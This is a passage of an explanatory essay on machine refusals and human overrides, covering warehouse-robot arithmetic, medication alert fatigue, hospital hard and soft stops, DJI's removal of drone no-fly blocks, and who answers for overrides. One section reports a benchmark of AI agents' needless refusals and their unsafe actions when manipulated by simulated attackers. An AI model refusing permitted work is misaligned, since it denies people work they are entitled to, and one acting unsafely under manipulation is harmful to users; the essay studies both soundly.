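If the robot refuses only 0.5% of safe commands, the unwarranted refusals fall to about 5 and the share of refusals that are correct rises to 66%. Catching every unsafe command would raise the original 16% only to 17%. The share also depends on how common unsafe commands are in the workplace. If 100 of the 1,000 commands were unsafe, a robot with the same 5% error rate would be right in 68% of its refusals.

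Real systems can do worse than 16%. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists judged only 105 of 1,799 alerts (5.8%) both correct in content and relevant to the patient.

Psychologists have studied the "cry wolf" effect, or how people respond to alarms that are often false. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues interrupted people doing a demanding task with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About nine in ten people answered alarms at roughly the rate they were genuine, so when a quarter of the alarms were genuine, they answered about a quarter of them. Most of the others answered nearly all or nearly none.

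Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike, because people ignore genuine ones at the same rate as false ones. At 16%, it is worth heeding every refusal if an accident is more than about five times as bad as a needless stop, which it usually will be. The table shows what happens if supervisors match anyway and override the rest. The last column includes the unsafe commands the robot failed to catch.

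| Unsafe commands caught | Safe commands refused | Refusals per 1,000 commands | Share that are right | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 16% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 14 | 66% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 13 | 62% | 5.1 |

With no safety check, the robot would carry out 10 unsafe actions, so the cautious robot in the first row prevents very little. The robot in the third row misses four times as many hazards but still ends up safer, because supervisors believe it more often. If supervisors couldn't override refusals, the robot in the first row would be safer, with 0.5 unsafe actions compared with 2 for the robot in the third row.

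Designers can sometimes reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. Van der Sijs tested six Dutch hospital ordering systems that used the same national drug database. The systems gave an alert in 38 to 79% of the cases that needed one, and gave no alert in 11 to 84% of the cases that didn't. The more problems a system caught, the fewer false alarms it raised.

Cutting alerts crudely is riskier. When the Dutch database revised its rules for the heart-rhythm alerts, van der Sijs checked the new rules against 49 patients. They would have produced 53% fewer alerts but identified only 47% of the patients at risk. The new rules still left out many risk factors unrelated to the drugs.

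### Can a reason help people sort refusals?

Matching is less of a problem when people can tell true alarms from false ones. Christopher Wickens and colleagues reported in 2009 that nearly half of the collision warnings at several American air traffic control centres were false, yet controllers at centres with more false warnings were no less likely to respond. Controllers can look at the two aircraft on their screens and judge whether a warning is real.

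A specific reason could give a supervisor something similar. Take the 59 refusals from the first row of the table, and suppose that the robot has two grounds for refusing. Its scale is reliable, and its camera often mistakes a hanging coat for a person:

| Reason given | Right | Unwarranted | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too heavy" | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| "Person nearby" | 3.5 | 47.5 | 7% |
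| "Safety limit" (for both) | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

A supervisor who hears only "safety limit" will learn to doubt every refusal. With the specific reasons, the supervisor can learn to believe the scale, but may also learn to dismiss "person nearby" without looking, and the 3.5 correct warnings of that kind protect somebody else. A message that gives the location ("person behind the blue rack") would make a glance more likely, since it takes a second to check. (The Therac-25's operators had neither a useful reason nor a view of the patient, and learned to press "P".)

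A 2002 hospital study by Oppenheim and colleagues, included in the review by van der Sijs, is encouraging. It covered alerts about wrong doses for patients with kidney problems. Doctors overrode 68% of all the alerts but only 48% of the correct ones. Since somewhat over a third of the alerts were false, these figures imply that doctors overrode practically all the false ones. That is much better than matching, although the doctors still let through a lot of wrong doses.

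Doctors at the hospital in Alabama overrode alerts for serious and minor reactions at almost the same rate. Each alert listed the patient's recorded reaction, so doctors could see whether it was a rash or a life-threatening collapse. They overrode 98.5% of the alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction and 98.9% of the others. Only 9.7% of alerts involved the exact drug in the patient's allergy record rather than a related one, and doctors overrode 98.7% of those.

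Many of these overrides may have been safe, because in 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before. Yet doctors overrode alerts just as often (98.8% of the time) when the hospital had no record of an earlier dose. Masud and colleagues suggest that overriding may have become automatic. In outpatient care, by contrast, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were only 3% as high when the patient had already received the drug as when they had not.

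The difference may depend on whether people still read the message. Van der Sijs watched 18 junior doctors enter orders for six invented patients under time pressure, then asked them to explain what they had done. She judged that a quarter of them had alert fatigue, and they admitted to simply clicking alerts away. No wording can help someone who has stopped reading, so if most of a robot's refusals are unwarranted, reducing those should come before improving its explanations.

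### How often AI agents refuse needlessly

Robots that use language models to decide what to refuse may inherit the models' tendency to refuse without good reason. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as software agents that work with files, messages and databases over long conversations. Some simulated users had legitimate requests, and others tried to manipulate the agent. Rates of unwarranted refusal ranged from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3.

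Models that refused more were not safer overall. Mistral Large 3 also had the highest rate of unsafe actions (58%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest (2%). Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the expected trade-off, with few unsafe actions (4%) but a fairly high rate of unwarranted refusal (17%). A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a model that often refuses will rarely act unsafely.

These rates apply to whole conversations, which averaged 14.7 turns. If needless refusals were spread evenly, 7% per conversation would be about 0.5% per turn, and 33% would be about 2.7%. In the warehouse example, with 95% of unsafe commands caught, 66% of refusals would be right at the lower rate and 26% at the higher rate. The conversion is rough, because not every turn contains a command and many of the simulated users were attackers. A physical robot's cameras and scales would also make mistakes, so its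 refusals could be wrong more often than estimated here.

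## Who may lift a constraint once the reason is known

If a person can overrule the machine, the reason given for a refusal may be their only safeguard against the hazard, so it has to help them judge whether to go ahead. Someone who can't overrule it can still use the reason to see what to fix or whom to call, but the reason doesn't affect whether the machine acts.

A warehouse could let the supervisor decide about the 34 kg crate, give the decision to a second person such as a safety manager, or let nobody lift the limit. A limit that nobody can lift, called a hard stop, works even when people are hurried, mistaken or not reading. A soft stop, which the supervisor can lift, allows for the machine being wrong, which the person on the spot may be the first to notice. Requiring a second person's approval is meant to provide both benefits, but it takes longer.

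### Two trials in Philadelphia

The blood thinner warfarin can cause serious bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres to usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened, or to a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes the method of certifying as deliberately inconvenient.

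Clinicians did not repeat the order within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) under usual practice. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because treatment was delayed for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it from anyone would be unethical.

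The trial varied how hard it was to override the refusal. Both groups faced the same danger of bleeding, and the trial didn't compare different explanations of that danger, so the result can't show what better wording would have achieved. The ten-minute limit also makes the stop look slightly more effective than it was, because the trial counted it as a success even when a doctor got the order through after fifteen minutes.

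Whether the stop did more good than harm depends on how dangerous the blocked orders were. Clinicians dropped 111 of the 194 orders, compared with about 26 expected at the usual-practice rate. The stop prevented roughly 85 repeat orders, but it also delayed four patients' treatment. It did more good than harm if more than about one in 21 of those repeat orders would have caused harm as serious as a delay. The main result measures orders, not bleeds, so it doesn't show whether the stop met that threshold.

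The same group tested a milder measure in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), which covered 1,963 clinicians and orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group of clinicians saw an ordinary warning. The second group had to respond to the alert and, according to the trial's registration, the University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, had to pause and enter a reason for overriding it. The second group dropped the order after 25% of alerts, compared with 28% for the ordinary warning. The estimate is imprecise, so a small benefit is possible, but not one close to the effect of the nearly hard stop.

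The two trials aren't a clean comparison because they involved different drugs. Strom considers the antibiotic's interaction one of very few shown to matter, which might have made clinicians more willing to give way. Under usual practice, though, they gave way less often over the antibiotic than over the painkillers.

### A phone call to the laboratory

In 2011 Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, began trying to stop doctors from ordering the same laboratory test twice in a day. *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014) reports that doctors ignored the first version, an alert they could override. The next version blocked the order and displayed the latest result. Doctors insisted on a way around the block, so anyone who still wanted the test could phone the laboratory and explain why. They did so for 3% of orders. Procop (2014), who helped lead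 the project, counted 11,790 blocked orders in two years and found no reports of ill effects.

A stop that doctors could dismiss on screen did much worse than the phone-call stop. *Reducing duplicate testing* (2015) reports that the phone-call stop was 92.3% effective and the dismissible alert 42.6%. By 2024 the gap had widened to 99% against about 15%, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship*, which also reports that doctors have tended to dismiss more of the alerts over time. Both kinds of stop display earlier results where they exist, so the information on the screen probably doesn't explain the gap. Differences between hospitals might explain some of it, because the dismissible alerts ran at regional hospitals, where half the practitioners were in private practice and many handed written orders to a clerk.

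Many doctors at the main hospital had not read the hard stop's message. Physician's Weekly reports that they tried to get past it several times before realising that they had to call. The stop still blocked them, but their repeated attempts make the override rate per test look lower than it is. In 2024 the alert fired 14,952 times and doctors obtained 107 overrides, or 0.7% of alerts. If they tried three times for each test, the rate per test would be about 2%.

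*Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of alert in one hospital, one after the other. Both discouraged testing patients on laxatives for the gut infection *C. difficile*. The soft stop did not change the hospital's infection rate, although for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it. The hard stop lowered the rate. However, hospitals report infections by counting positive tests, so blocking tests may lower the count even if just as many patients are ill.

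### When a reminder is enough

Soft measures can work well when people have just overlooked something. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, put a red highlight around the checkbox of anything staff had already ordered during a patient's visit. Unintentional duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for radiology. Duplicate drug orders, which were already rare, showed no clear change. This was a before-and-after study in one department, so something else may have contributed.

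The highlight appeared before anyone had chosen, so there was no refusal to override. A robot could likewise display the crate's weight beside its own limit before the supervisor gives the order. Horng and colleagues also object that the savings claimed for the phone-call stop leave out the time doctors spent calling.

A physician quoted by Rice would try milder measures first and keep hard stops for extreme cases, such as a dose that would kill any patient. That fits the Philadelphia result. Blocking a second blood test usually does little harm, because the doctor already has a recent result, but two of Strom's patients were waiting for an antibiotic.

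### Asking a second person

At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wants to prescribe two drugs that should not be taken together has to select a reason and phone a pharmacist for a password, which changes daily. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) examined a year of these alerts. After they merged repeats, 170 alerts remained, of which doctors overrode 111 (65.3%). They found no recorded harm from the overridden combinations.

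Cleveland's doctors also had to make a phone call, yet they overrode only about 3% of their stops. The most likely explanation is that most of them could do without a second blood test, while many doctors in Hokkaido believed their patients needed both drugs. Having to call deters people from making requests they don't care much about, but it does less to stop someone with a strong reason, good or bad. This fits the research on bypassed machine guards.

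A call adds a check only if the second person knows something the first does not, as the railway signaller does. A pharmacist knows about drugs, but the hospital's system recorded only that the pharmacist had issued a password, not whether the pharmacist and the caller had discussed the patient. If a warehouse safety manager reads out a code to anyone who rings, the robot's refusal is just a soft stop that takes longer to override.

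The second person can make the first contact. When Penn Medicine announced the trial's results, pharmacists at its hospitals were calling prescribers who ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, which is sometimes justified. A robot could similarly alert the safety manager as soon as it refuses. The supervisor wouldn't have to search for the right number, but the alerts would be unbearable for the manager if the robot refused 59 times a day.

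### DJI removes its no-fly blocks

Until January 2025, drones made by the Chinese company DJI would not start their motors in restricted zones in the United States, such as those around airports, unless the pilot took extra steps to get an unlock code. From 13 January, DJI's updated flight apps displayed these areas as "enhanced warning zones", which still showed pilots where the limit was but let them dismiss the warning and fly.

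DJI (2025) points out that it introduced the blocks voluntarily in 2013, when there were few rules for drones. Regulators have since mapped restricted areas, and many drones now broadcast their identity and position through Remote ID, which helps the authorities find offenders. DJI also cites the principle that the operator bears final responsibility. It had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

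Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes DJI's former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, who saw substantial evidence that the blocks had improved aviation safety. He worried most about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Remote ID is an incomplete substitute for the blocks because pilots can switch it off on drones lighter than 250 g, and Commercial UAV News' *The Report That Might Explain the Delay in Part 108* reports that only 50% of drones complied in April 2025.

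A former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News, remembers dozens of pilots in restricted airspace switching their drones off and on, apparently to find out why the motors wouldn't start. The delay gave police time to reach them before take-off. This is a rare case in which confusion about a refusal made everyone safer. If the pilots had received a clear message, the block would still have kept the drones on the ground, and some pilots would presumably have left without a police visit. Others would have looked for an unlock code sooner.

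### Did more drones fly where they shouldn't?

Reports of drones near US airports rose 11%, from 1,674 in 2024 to 1,859 in 2025, according to ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026). The table gives quarterly counts, the first from Airspace Watch's *Q3 2025 UAS Trends* (2025) and the rest from Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026).

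| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 411 | 320 |
| April to June | 617 | 601 |
| July to September | 532 | |
| October to December | 304 | |

The 411 reports in early 2025 were 25.6% more than a year before, which implies about 327 in early 2024. By early 2026 the count had fallen back to roughly that level, although the blocks had not returned. The jump from 320 to 601 fits the tendency of sightings to rise in warm weather, and 601 is slightly below the figure for the previous spring. Khan (2026), in *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?*, nevertheless treats the jump as a sign of a national security crisis.

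These numbers are a poor measure of what DJI's change did, for several reasons:

- More people were flying. Automated approvals for flights in controlled airspace rose 9.2% in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*.
- The counts are reports from pilots, the public and police, as the FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* explains, and not confirmed violations. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, found no evidence of a drone after one such report at Newark in June 2026. If half the reports in 2024 concerned something else, and that number stayed constant, an 11% rise in reports would mean a 22% rise in drones.
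- DJI replaced its own maps with the FAA's in the same update, so the zones changed along with the refusal. Pilots also had to install the update.
- Fines, licence suspensions and a US ban on new Chinese-made drones, which Bode (2026) describes, may have held down the figures for 2026.

*Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026) reports 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 over the previous seven years combined. Of the 218, 184 were at two fires near Los Angeles that began before DJI removed its flight blocks. On 9 January, four days before the removal, a small drone there tore a hole in a firefighting aircraft's wing. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, lists the removal as a safety concern, but its flight data end in November 2024, so the concern is a forecast.

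The airport figures make a very large and lasting rise in sightings unlikely, but they can't show that the change was harmless, because even a few extra drones in a flight path could matter.

### Writing down why

A middle course lets people override a refusal if they write down a reason. In a trial with 248 clinicians at 47 American practices, an alert appeared when a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that didn't call for one. According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the alert summarised the guideline and prompted the clinician to write a justification in their own words. Colleagues would see the justification in the patient's record, and if the clinician left the box empty, the record would state that none was given.

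Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices with this alert and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. After adjustment, the alert accounted for about seven percentage points of the fall. Another version of the software, which suggested treatments other than antibiotics, had an estimated benefit of five points that was not statistically significant. This counts slightly against the view that offering a good alternative produces most of the benefit.

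The benefit depended on keeping the alert in place. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that in the year after the researchers removed the alert, inappropriate prescribing in that group rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, which was no longer significantly lower than in the control practices.

It is unclear why written reasons worked here but had no effect in Strom's painkiller trial. One possible reason is that these clinicians knew colleagues would read what they wrote. The antibiotics were also easier to give up, because the patients didn't need them. The alert both gave clinicians a reason and required one from them, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

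Written reasons can also reveal faults in the rule. *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing* describes an alert at an academic medical centre that prompted doctors to explain why they wanted to repeat a genetic test. It prevented 99 orders, and doctors overrode it seven times. In five of those cases the test had changed since the patient last had it, so whoever maintained the alert could have updated it to account for new versions. In Hokkaido, where doctors chose from a list of buttons, nearly all the reasons were the uninformative "others".

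### Three readers of one refusal

The person at the machine, the person who can release it and anyone who investigates later need different information. In the warehouse, the supervisor is the person at the machine, and a safety manager might be the one who can release it.

| Reader | What they need | For the crate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | What stopped the robot, what would release it, and whom to ask | "34 kg, limit 25. Take out 9 kg or call the safety desk." |
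| Safety manager | Who is at risk, what the robot can't check, and how often this has happened | The limit protects people on the ramp. Two are there now. This is the third request today. |
| Investigator | Every reading and check, the exact message, who overrode it, when and why | The full log, including checks that the crate passed |

*Approaches to developing and implementing a molecular diagnostics stewardship program*, an expert report for laboratories, recommends that an alert briefly explain why it has appeared and help the person take a better course of action. Such an alert suits the supervisor, but the safety manager needs more, most importantly information that doesn't come from the supervisor, such as a camera view of the ramp.

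An investigator needs details that would slow everybody else down. The log should keep the message the supervisor saw, because a record of the true cause doesn't show what the supervisor knew. It should also include the reason for the override. *Clinicians' Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* points out that people who oversee antibiotic use have to treat a prescription with no recorded reason much like an inappropriate one. A humanoid that waits for its operator to restart it should also record what the operator knew at the time.

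### Who answers for an override

For drones, the authorities hold the pilot responsible. The FAA revoked one pilot's licence for flying in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago in September 2025. Skores (2026), in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, reports charges against a 26-year-old in Texas who was trying to film a church.

A person who overrides a refusal can fairly be blamed if they knew the risk they were accepting and had the right to accept it. Suppose the robot reports that the crate is too heavy to carry safely past the people on the ramp, and the supervisor sends the robot up anyway. The supervisor is then responsible for any injury, and arguably should never have had the power to decide alone. If the message was only "safety limit", the manufacturer shares the blame, because the supervisor may have thought that only the robot's joints were at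 risk. A safety manager who approved the lift without asking about the ramp also shares the blame.

Whoever imposes a hard stop is responsible for its needless refusals, which is why the review board in Philadelphia ended the trial over four delays. A manufacturer that wants to avoid blame therefore has a motive to replace its hard stops with warnings, whether or not people heed them. Employers can likewise shift blame to staff by letting them override limits. If staff override the same limit 40 times a month and no manager asks why, the company has in practice raised the limit and should share responsibility for the result with the last person who overrode it.
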